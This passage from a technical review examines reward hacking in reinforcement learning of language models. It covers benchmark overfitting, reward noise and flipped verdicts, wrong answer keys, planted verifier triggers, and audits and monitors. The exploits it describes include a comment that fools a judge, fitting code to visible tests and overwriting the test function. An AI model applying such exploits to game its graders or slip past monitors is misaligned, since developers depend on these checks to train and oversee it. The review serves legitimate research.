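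Neither explanation guarantees that a determined optimizer will do as little harm, especially if it receives several scores at once. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. Every submission sent each prompt at random to one of two existing models, and a majority vote over the successful submissions produced the final system. When the attacker saw only new record highs in the overall score, the final system ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 48.5% of trials. The rate was 95.2% when the attacker saw a submission's score on every task unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on all of them.

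On one of the benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi also required each reported improvement to exceed half a percentage point, much as the Ladder would. The rate of false winners fell from 56% to 8.4% when submissions were judged by overall score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% when they were judged by their scores on each task. A submission judged on many criteria has more ways to set a record. They prove that the amount of test data needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, up to the square root of the number of submissions.

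Automated developers also overfit without intending to attack. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), language models searching for better programs wrote code that fitted the configurations used to evaluate it. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds. They used an evaluation set of 2,000 examples to decide which changes to keep. When they adopted whichever change scored best, nearly 20% of the adopted changes did not improve performance on separate data.

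Their remedy, REUSE, tells the language model only which change it has adopted, if any, and makes the statistical test strict enough to cover every possible history of such decisions. After 100 rounds with three adoptions, there are about 83 million possible histories, but the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of that number. At a 5% error level, an improvement therefore has to be roughly three times as large as it would for a single test. Across 30 runs, REUSE adopted no false improvements, but its final programs gained about as much accuracy as those chosen by the simple rule (7.02 percentage points against 7.04). In this experiment, the false improvements made the record of progress less reliable but had little effect on final accuracy.

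### Sampling error and a wrong measure

All of these guarantees concern the difference between a score on a finite sample and the same score on the whole population. They assume that the score measures the right thing. For a policy whose grader scores its outputs on a holdout set of prompts, let $\hat G$ be the average score on those prompts, $G$ the average score over all prompts of that kind, and $Q$ the true quality of the work on the same scale. Then

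$$\hat G - Q = (\hat G - G) + (G - Q).$$

The first bracket is sampling error, which Thresholdout and the Ladder control. The second is error from a misspecified measure, which neither more data nor carefully chosen noise in the holdout's answers will reduce.

Judge B from the first section accepts every wrong program that contains the comment "all tests pass". Suppose it also accepts correct programs, and a policy adds the comment to everything it writes. The policy then scores 100% on the training prompts, the holdout prompts and any new prompts. Thresholdout finds no gap between the training and holdout scores and will almost certainly return 100% without using any of its budget. That figure correctly predicts the score judge B would award on new prompts, even if every program is wrong.

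The lookup table that passed five date tests is a different case. The share of all date pairs that a program gets right is a sound measure, and the table scores well only because it was tested on the five pairs it fits. It would fail on fresh pairs, so a large hidden set that the policy could query only through something like Thresholdout would protect against such tables. In the example, though, the policy could read the tests, and restricting the reported score can't make up for that. And a program that overwrites the function that tests it would pass on any set of date pairs, hidden or not.

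Some of a reward model's mistakes come from having too few human comparisons, and others come from preferences that most raters share, such as a liking for confident answers. A holdout set of comparisons offers limited protection even against the first kind, because its guarantee applies only to the population that the comparisons came from, and training moves the policy toward outputs unlike those the raters saw.

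### Few uses on rewards so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of Thresholdout or the Ladder to the rewards in reinforcement learning. Part of the difficulty is that both methods work by withholding most of the signal. If the Ladder scored a group of 16 outputs and none was a clear improvement on the previous best, all 16 would receive the same reward, and a policy trained with GRPO would learn nothing from them. (Making reward-model scores coarser without withholding them is the subject of a later section.)

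These methods are better suited to occasional decisions about a whole model, such as which saved version of a policy to keep. REUSE makes decisions like this, and *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) gives a related guarantee for coding agents. It limits how much performance any accepted update can lose, even though every update is tested on the same validation tasks. A developer could choose among versions of a policy in the same way, while rewarding individual outputs as usual. That would guard against choosing a version that scored well on the test prompts by chance, but not against choosing one that had learned to exploit the grader.

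The closest use of differential privacy on rewards comes after training, in best-of-$n$ selection, where a model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As $n$ grows, the highest score is increasingly likely to result from an error by the reward model. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) instead selects an answer at random, favoring higher scores, and proves that the average error in the selected answer's score then stays below a finite limit, whereas it keeps growing if the top score always wins. But random selection also limits the benefit from real quality. The selected answer's win rate against an ordinary answer, as scored by the reward model, stops short of 100%.

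## Random noise on scores and verdicts

Thresholdout limits the number of noisy answers, so an analyst can't average the noise away. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so a policy can produce the same exploit thousands of times in a training run, and the grader scores it with fresh noise each time. Training responds to the average of those scores, which random noise doesn't change.

### Why the best policy stays the same

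Suppose a grader gives the output $x$ a score $r(x)$, and the developer adds a random amount $\varepsilon$ that has a mean of zero and doesn't depend on the output. The average reward of any policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)+\varepsilon]=\mathbb{E}[r(x)]+\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=\mathbb{E}[r(x)].$$

Adding zero-mean noise to scores doesn't change any policy's average, so the policy with the highest average without noise still has the highest with it, even if it relies on an exploit. Noise with a nonzero mean doesn't help either, because it adds the same constant to every policy's average.

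The noise also averages out over many training samples. Training reinforces an output too much when the noise raises its score and too little when the noise lowers it. GRPO complicates this slightly because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Noise increases that standard deviation, so differences between the noise-free scores have less effect. But if the outputs in a group receive independent noise from the same distribution, an output with a higher noise-free score still gets a higher advantage on average.

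Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, apply this argument to dropout, which switches off a random part of a neural network each time it runs. They wanted to explain an experiment from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which trained an image generator to score well with a network that rates how attractive a picture is. Such training tends to make the generator produce one high-scoring image over and over. The researchers tried to prevent this by applying dropout to the rating network, but the images still lost their variety at dropout rates as high as 0.95.

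Let $r_u(x)$ be the score of image $x$ when $u$ records which parts of the rating network are switched off. Because $u$ doesn't depend on the image, the generator's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}[r_u(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x}[\tilde r(x)],\qquad \tilde r(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u}[r_u(x)].$$

The new score $\tilde r$ is a fixed function of the image, so training with dropout amounts to maximizing a different fixed reward. The generator with the highest average reward produces only images with the highest $\tilde r$, since moving probability to them from any lower-scoring image would raise the average.

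Jena and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is an unavoidable result of maximizing average reward, not a sign of deficient rewards as the 2023 paper had suggested. But by reward hacking they mean the loss of variety, which even a perfect grader would cause, because the best policy would always produce the single best image. The grader still determines whether the image the policy favors is a good picture or an exploit. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that dropout doesn't preserve variety, but only indirect evidence about exploits.

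In the same experiments, the 2023 researchers had more success with methods that keep the generator close to its starting point. They trained on one reward model and measured quality with another. Scaling down the changes training made to the generator's weights worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty.

### Dropout creates a different grader

Zero-mean noise and dropout fail as defenses for different reasons. Zero-mean noise does not change any output's average score, so an exploit is worth as much as before. Dropout can change average scores, and therefore which output scores best on average. This might remove a particular exploit or create a new one.

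Suppose a reward model adds up the strengths of two signs of quality, up to a maximum score of 2. An honest output shows both signs with strength 1, while an exploit shows only one, with strength 2, so both score 2. The developer then applies dropout, which independently ignores each sign half of the time and doubles its strength otherwise. The honest output still scores 2 unless dropout removes both signs, so it averages 1.5. The exploit scores 2 only when its one sign survives, so it averages 1, and the policy now earns more reward on average from the honest output.

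A small change to the reward model reverses the result. Suppose the model subtracts 1 from the sum, and its score has no maximum but can't go below zero. Without dropout, both outputs score 1. With dropout, the honest output scores 3 when both signs are kept, 1 when one is kept and 0 when neither is, for an average of 1.25. The exploit scores 3 or 0, for an average of 1.5, so training now favors the exploit.

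In both cases the developer could compute the averages and use them as an ordinary reward without any dropout. Any protection comes from the new averages and not from the unpredictability. (The same is true of Rubric Dropout, a method in a later section that removes criteria from a judge's instructions at random.)

### How long noise can hide an exploit

Noise does make the averages harder to learn. Suppose an exploit scores 1.0, honest work scores 0.8, and the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. After $n$ samples of each, the difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. For the true gap of 0.2 to equal two standard errors,

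$$0.2 = 2\sqrt{2/n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = 200.$$

In general, the number of samples of each kind is $8\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Delta$ is the gap. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the number of samples.

An honest improvement from 0.8 to 1.0 would also take 200 samples of each kind to detect. The noise doesn't depend on how an output earned its score, so it delays an honest improvement as much as an exploit with the same score gain.

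GRPO updates the policy whether or not a difference in scores is statistically significant, but the same calculation shows when the consistent effect of that difference outweighs the random effects of noise. If half of a large group scores 1.0 and half scores 0.8, the advantages without noise are +1 and −1. With noise of standard deviation 1 added to each score, the advantages average about +0.1 and −0.1, and individual advantages vary around those averages with a standard deviation of about 1.

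A delay of a few hundred samples is short in practice. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, collected 768 outputs at every step of their coding runs, 16 for each of 48 prompts. If half of those outputs used the exploit, a single step would provide enough evidence. If only 1% did, collecting 200 examples would take 20,000 outputs, or about 26 steps of a run that lasted at least 260.

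The delay may even be longer for honest work than for exploits. An exploit such as adding the comment "all tests pass" can work on every prompt, so every prompt supplies evidence for it. A technique that solves one kind of problem is rewarded only on the few prompts that involve that kind of problem.

Noise has the best chance of helping if the exploit offers a small gain over honest work and training ends early. Detecting the gain from failure (a score of 0) to honest work (0.8) takes only about 13 samples of each kind, while detecting the gain from honest work to the exploit (1.0) takes 200. A short run could therefore end after the policy has learned to do the task but before it has learned the exploit. On a hard problem, the policy learns the exploit first, because honest improvements are small and harder to detect than the exploit's immediate jump from 0 to 1.

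### Flipped verdicts and the factor J

For a verifier that returns only pass or fail, the natural way to add noise is to flip some of the verdicts. Let FPR be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that pass, and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of correct outputs that fail. If the errors are random, a correct output earns $1-\text{FNR}$ on average and a wrong one earns $\text{FPR}$. The difference is

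$$J = 1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}.$$

For a verifier that gives a reward of 1 or 0, Youden's index $J$ is the average reward for correct outputs minus the average reward for wrong ones. A perfect verifier has $J=1$. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, correct outputs earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so $J=0.7$. A developer who flips each of a perfect verifier's verdicts with probability $f$ reduces $J$ to $1-2f$.

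Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use $J$ to predict how a policy changes under GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's outputs that are wrong. The average advantage of a correct output exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In the simplest version of their model, the share of wrong outputs then changes at the rate

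$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. One factor of $p(1-p)$ reflects that training needs both correct and wrong outputs to compare. The other arises because a given change in the policy's internal scores moves a probability less when it is already near 0 or 1.

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

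- If $J>0$, correct outputs earn more on average and the share of wrong outputs falls toward zero.
- If $J=0$, correct and wrong outputs earn the same, and only chance moves the policy.
- If $J<0$, wrong outputs earn more and eventually take over.

As long as $J$ is positive, noise affects how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at $J=0.5$. Their equation gives half the normal speed when half of the outputs are wrong and the developer flips 25% of verdicts. At the same flip rate, the speed is about a third of normal when 90% of outputs are correct, because false negatives then make the verdicts vary much more than a perfect verifier's would.

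A KL penalty changes this result. Training then settles where the pull toward the starting model balances the push from the reward. A smaller $J$ weakens that push, so more outputs remain wrong. Suppose half of the starting model's outputs are wrong, and training with the penalty on exact verdicts would leave 7% wrong. By their equation, flipping 25% of the verdicts with the same penalty would leave about 18% wrong, however long training continued.

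### What flips do to an exploit

The factor $J$ compares correct outputs with wrong ones, but an exploit is a wrong output that the verifier treats as correct. If an output passes with probability $s$ before the flips, it passes with probability

$$f+(1-2f)s$$

afterward. All differences in average reward shrink by the same factor. Take the policy from an earlier section that solves a problem honestly 70% of the time but passes every time with an exploit. If the developer flips 20% of verdicts, honest work earns 0.62 and the exploit earns 0.80. The gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.18, and so has every gap that would teach the policy to solve more problems honestly. Flipping more than half of the verdicts would make the exploit unprofitable, but it would also reward failure over success.

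A high $J$ at the start of training does not protect against systematic errors. If judge B from the first section accepts all correct programs, its $J$ starts at 0.9 and falls to zero as more of the incorrect programs include the comment it favors. The equation gives the direction of learning at each moment, but the prediction that training will reach the same endpoint assumes $J$ stays positive.

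### Flipping the verdict on each program

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program it wrote to get the true verdict, then randomly flipped that verdict at chosen rates. They used groups of eight programs and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each, and measured the share of 594 other problems that the policy solved on its first attempt. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

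| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at $J=0$, as predicted. But after 1,410 steps, the noisy runs ended well below the noise-free run. At $J=0.7$ the policy gained 5.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 without noise. The runs were too short to show whether the policy at $J=0.7$ would have caught up.

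At $J=0.3$, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formulas for the end of training, but the start of training explains it better. When only 13% of programs are correct, a verifier that makes only false negatives passes few programs, all of them correct, while one that makes only false positives passes mostly wrong programs. For groups of eight at that level of accuracy, the average advantage gap between correct and wrong programs is about 25% larger with the false negatives. The formulas for the end of training imply that false negatives should do more damage, because the share of wrong outputs falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ without them and only $1/t$ with them.

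### Flipping a whole group at once

The damage also depends on whether the outputs in a group share the same flips. Plesner and colleagues trained models on 374 simple Python problems, each with three unit tests, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. They flipped 10% of test results in four ways, choosing the flips at random again each time a problem came up. The table shows the average reward at the end of training, measured with exact tests on 90 other problems. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609.

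| What each random choice flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact results) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every program in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flips that a whole group shared did less damage than flips of individual programs or results. Many of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, but the algebra gives a reason to expect some difference. Flipping every result in a group changes each reward $r$ to $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage. With probability $f$ the group pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, and otherwise in exactly the right one. On average,

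$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-f)A + f(-A) = (1-2f)A.$$

The comparison between programs is unchanged in 90% of groups. If the developer instead flips each program's verdict independently with 10% probability, a group of 16 keeps all its original verdicts only $0.9^{16}$, or 19%, of the time. Independent flips do the most harm on hard problems. If one program in 16 is correct and rewards are pass or fail, they wrongly pass an average of 1.5 of the 15 failures, so most of the positive reinforcement in that group goes to wrong programs.

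Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per setting. Averaged over two late evaluations, the reward was 0.890 with exact results, 0.884 with 20% of groups flipped, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. At 50%, where the test results carry no information on average, the reward was 0.355 and varied widely between runs. Those runs still had a useful training signal, because the researchers never flipped the penalty for presenting no code.

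The loss at 20% was only 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 1.8. Flipping a whole group preserves or reverses every comparison in it, including the one between an exploit and an honest program. The average push toward the exploit therefore shrinks by the same factor as the push from every other comparison, which makes the flip both mild and a poor defense.

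A real judge's errors can do more damage than most of these flips. In two further runs, Plesner and colleagues had a language model predict the test results instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy ended at 0.869, about the same as with 30% of groups flipped. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652, below the 0.812 it reached with 40% of groups flipped. The small judge recognized more than 90% of passing results, but it also approved many failing ones. The scores it gave on the training problems kept rising while the policy's results on exact tests of the other problems declined. This is the pattern one would expect from a policy exploiting systematic errors, but the researchers did only one run per judge and didn't identify a particular exploit.

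### Why other models tolerate less

The survey by Gupta and Joshi shows how much these results depend on the model and the training method. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.85% when trained with exact rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. A 30% flip rate gives $J=0.4$, so the theory predicts slower learning and no collapse.

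El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts independently and recorded accuracy losses from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, and the theory also predicts lower final accuracy under those two conditions. They also left out clipping, which normally limits how much a single GRPO update can change the policy. In a short test, restoring it raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

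Some models improve even when the reward carries no information. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, for which $J=0$, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations: clipping may amplify habits the model already had, the model may be strong enough to improve anyway, or it may have seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each one, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%, which supports the last explanation.

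A developer can't use the tolerance measured on one model to decide how much noise is safe for another. The published evidence is also skewed toward one model family, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026) studied errors in the answer key in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and their conclusion seems to contradict the tolerance for flipped verdicts. Shao and colleagues had built a training set from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that were marked wrong, so every answer in it was supposed to be incorrect. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent expression. They used stronger language models and manual checks to remove 16.4%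 of the set, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

Across three groups of mathematics benchmarks, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct answers. It did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in the required box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. When allowed more than one attempt at each problem, the trained model also scored below the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points.

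The two sets of results are about different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues made fresh random choices each time a problem came up, so a wrong program that passed once would usually fail the next time. With a wrong answer key, the same wrong answer passes every time and the right one always fails. The false-negative rate for that problem is 100%, so $J$ equals minus the false-positive rate and is negative whenever the policy sometimes gives the answer in the key. This error is systematic because it depends on the prompt and the content of the output, so more training reinforces it instead of averaging it out.

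These keys were also easy to match, because the wrong answers came from the model that Zhu and Kang then trained. The model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong keys than from the correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already tends to make.

Training with random whole numbers as the answers instead left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Almost every output fails against such answers, and a group in which every output fails has no effect in GRPO. The groups that do affect training are therefore mostly ones in which an output happened to match the random number, so the policy learns mainly from chance matches.

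A percentage of flipped verdicts isn't comparable to the same percentage of wrong answer keys. Flipping half of all verdicts removes the signal from every problem, and Lv and colleagues found no learning at that rate. If half of the answer keys are wrong, problems with correct keys are still graded correctly. Zhu and Kang trained policies on such a mixture using five methods meant to improve on GRPO, and these policies finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below one trained on correct answers. Answer-key errors are worse in one way, though, because longer training can make up for random flips but not for a key that is wrong every time it is used.

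One of the five methods corrects the training updates for a known rate of random errors. It didn't help even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate, because it assumes errors don't depend on the question.

They found similar losses with human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions and the database queries that answer them, and found errors in 372. Policies trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than policies trained on corrected ones. Adding random flips to such a dataset would weaken the push toward wrong and correct queries by the same factor.

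### Noise that is meant to speed up training

Some researchers add noise to rewards for a purpose unrelated to reward hacking. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) do so in *ReDit* partly because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every output earns the same reward. Identical rewards are common with pass-or-fail verdicts, especially on problems the policy always or never solves. They also observed sudden large updates at other times, which they attribute to outputs that switch from failing to passing after a small change in the policy.

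Reward Dithering adds small random noise with a mean of zero to each reward before GRPO computes the advantages. In the reported experiments, it matched ordinary GRPO with about 10% of the training steps, and it performed about 4% better when both trained for a similar time. On one set of tests, it reached higher accuracy after 1,000 steps than GRPO did after 9,000.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives even tiny noise a large effect on groups with equal rewards. Suppose four programs all fail, and the noise turns their rewards into 0.03, −0.05, 0.01 and 0.02. The advantages are then +0.88, −1.69, +0.24 and +0.56, as large as those in a group with real differences. Training makes three of the failed programs more likely and one less likely, by chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that these random changes help the policy explore new approaches and escape poor ones. Such small noise has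 little effect on a group that contains both passes and failures.

Wei and colleagues also prove that the noise leaves the average training update unchanged, which they present as an advantage because the policy still learns the original task. By the same average-reward argument as before, the method offers no protection if the original reward has an exploit. They don't claim that it does. They assume that rule-based rewards already resist reward hacking, and they want the policy to reach a high reward sooner. If the verifier did have an exploit, faster training and wider exploration could help the policy find it sooner.

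## Exploits that pay only some of the time

Random flips shrink every difference in reward by the same factor, so an exploit keeps its advantage over honest work. The exploit can lose that advantage if it fails at random while honest work keeps its full reward. The most direct evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who planted exploits in a verifier and varied how often one of them earned a reward.

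### Planted errors in an arithmetic verifier

The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so the researchers always knew the policy's true accuracy and could add whatever grading errors they chose. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four answers to each of 64 new problems per step. Both models started at about 20% correct.

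Some of the planted errors were random, and others rewarded a particular feature of the answer. The table shows accuracy after training, measured with the exact verifier on 500 other problems.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also passes half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Also passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
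| Also passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the policy learned to open its answers with that word and then work out the sum. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all of them earned full reward, which left the policy little to learn from. With "python", the policy moved toward a kind of answer that was almost always wrong, and training made correct answers less likely. The same patterns appeared across three random seeds.

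A verifier's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted how much it would harm accuracy. In one comparison, one verifier accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one, while another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at first but led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

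### Why one word did more damage than another

To explain the difference between the two words, they measure how strongly each one correlates with correct answers. They compute the advantage every output would receive from an exact verifier, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. This average is the trigger's conditional advantage. A positive value means outputs with the trigger are correct more often than the others.

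They then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The untrained model already used each of these phrases in 5% to 15% of its answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Conditional advantage | Phrase in 12–13% of answers at first | Phrase in 5–6% of answers at first |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% correct after training | 72% correct |
| Negative | 2% correct | 89% correct |

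Phrases associated with right answers spread and stopped progress early, even if they were fairly rare at first. A common phrase associated with wrong answers caused a collapse, but a rarer one did little harm because the policy learned to solve the problems without it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the grading error tied to that word had no effect on it.

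Gupta and Joshi condense this into a single predictor, the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. The product is near zero when the trigger is rare or unrelated to accuracy, and its sign distinguishes early plateaus from collapses. Egashira and colleagues report the two factors separately and don't fit a product.

### When the trigger pays half the time

In another test, wrong answers containing "python" passed with a fixed probability instead of every time. With an 80% chance of passing, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about 100 steps, and ended below the level it reached with the exact verifier. With a 50% chance, the policy didn't exploit the error at all, and its accuracy rose almost as fast as with the exact verifier.

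The rate at which the trigger earns reward explains the 50% result better than Gupta and Joshi's explanation, which is that the conditional advantage was too low. Exact verdicts determine the conditional advantage, so changing that rate doesn't affect it.

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability $h$ and an exploit is rewarded with probability $q$. The exploit earns more on average when $q>h$. With $q=0.5$, it earns 0.36 less than honest work if $h=0.86$, which is about Qwen's accuracy after exact training, and 0.15 more if $h=0.35$. A reward rate that deters an exploit on easy problems can therefore fail to deter it on hard ones, where an exploit is also most useful to the policy.

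By this comparison, the 50% trigger should have been attractive at the start of the experiment, when only about 20% of honest attempts succeeded. It probably failed to spread because honest work improved too quickly. Suppose $h$ rises from $h_0$ by a constant amount $s$ per step, and the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows at the rate $k(q-h)$, where $k$ measures how strongly training responds to a difference in reward. The ratio rises until $h$ reaches $q$, and by then its logarithm has grown by

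$$\frac{k(q-h_0)^2}{2s}.$$

With $h_0=0.2$, this growth is four times as large when the exploit is rewarded 80% of the time as when it is rewarded 50% of the time, because the initial gap is twice as large and lasts twice as long. Suppose the policy starts with one exploit per 100 honest attempts. If the ratio triples at the 50% rate, it peaks at 3 per 100. At the 80% rate, it grows by a factor of $3^4$ and peaks at 81 per 100. An exploit that is always rewarded never stops gaining, because $h$ never reaches 1. The three results in the experiment follow the same order.

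The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that honest work keeps improving at the same rate, because a policy that mostly exploits makes few honest attempts to learn from. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) models a related feedback loop, in which one part of the push toward accepted errors grows with the share of accepted outputs that are already errors. On a hard problem, honest accuracy starts low and rises slowly, so the exploit has more time to reach the point where this loop takes over.

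### Exploits that go along with honest work

The comparison of $q$ and $h$ applies to exploits that replace honest work, as "python" did. A policy can write "Certainly" and still solve the problem. It then earns the reward if the answer is right, and also earns it with probability $q$ if the answer is wrong, for an average of

$$h+(1-h)q.$$

This is more than $h$ whenever $q$ is above zero and some answers are wrong. Such an exploit therefore still increases expected reward, however rarely the grader rewards it.

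Rewarding an exploit only some of the time can still let the policy learn the task. When every answer contains the trigger, a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives $q$ on average, so being right adds $1-q$. At $q=1$ it adds nothing and learning stops. At $q=0.5$ the verifier behaves like one that passes half of all wrong answers at random ($J=0.5$, as defined in the previous section), and Qwen still reached 82.2% with that random verifier. Consistent with this, Egashira and colleagues found that training improved as they rewarded "Certainly" and near misses less often.

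They saw the same difference when they alternated between the flawed verifier and the exact one. Using the exact verifier at every tenth step prevented most of the damage from errors that had caused plateaus, but it only slowed the collapse caused by "python". Stopping that collapse required the exact verifier at every second step. Averaged over steps, the two schedules rewarded the exploit about 90% and 50% of the time, respectively.

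In most of these runs, though, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier ended up passing every answer. A developer who judged the runs by accuracy would call them successful, but if the exact checks then stopped, every wrong answer would earn full reward.

### Audits and penalties

In the reward test, the researchers knew the trigger and randomized the reward only for wrong answers that contained it. A developer who knew the trigger could withhold the reward every time. Unreliable rewards are useful as a defense only if they affect exploits the developer hasn't identified.

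Sometimes the exploit is unreliable because the policy can't carry it out consistently. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier passed any answer whose length fell within a certain range. The policy had trouble hitting the range, so in most settings fewer than 30% of its wrong answers passed, and the verifier's error only delayed learning. Wider ranges were easier to hit, so the share of wrong answers that passed rose to about 50% in some runs and accuracy leveled off early.

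A developer can also make an exploit's reward unreliable by auditing. Suppose an exploit always passes the usual verifier, but a slower and more accurate check examines a random share $a$ of the outputs that pass and cancels the reward for any exploit it finds. The exploit then earns the reward with probability $1-a$, while honest work still earns $h$. To make the exploit earn less on average than honest work, the developer has to audit more than a fraction $1-h$ of the passing outputs.

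A penalty reduces the number of audits. If a detected exploit also loses $c$ points, its average reward is $(1-a)-ac$, which is below $h$ when

$$a>\frac{1-h}{1+c}.$$

| Honest success rate | Audits needed, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 14% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 35% | 65% | 32.5% | 16% |
| 5% | 95% | 47.5% | 24% |

In the earlier example with $q=0.5$ and $h=0.35$, a penalty of 0.3 for each failed exploit would make the two rewards equal, and a penalty of 1 would reduce the exploit's average reward to zero. The penalty plays the same role as the applicants' cost of faking a certificate, since it doesn't shrink when the exploit pays less often.

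The penalty works only if the audit can tell an exploit from an honest failure. If the grader deducted $c$ points for every failure, honest work would average $h-(1-h)c$ points and the exploit $q-(1-q)c$. The exploit's advantage would be $(1+c)(q-h)$, so it would still score higher whenever $q$ exceeded $h$.

The verifier's verdicts alone can't make this distinction. Moya and colleagues study a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. They prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking a fall in correct responses. This is because two different sets of accepted responses could be the correct ones and still produce the same record. Audits help because they add information about which accepted responses are correct.

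### Random and systematic errors in a monitor

In practice, the audit would often be a monitor, a separate model or classifier that flags suspected exploits. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compares real monitors with ones that make random errors, using the coding task in which a policy could overwrite the function that tested its program. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained for 400 steps on 992 problems, about 20% of which it could solve at first. Each setting had ten runs with different seeds.

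A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, so a successful exploit earned 3.5. The researchers simulated imperfect monitors by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels (exploit or not), which made the monitors 90%, 70% or 50% accurate. They also used two real monitors, a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. A flag from any of these monitors led to a penalty.

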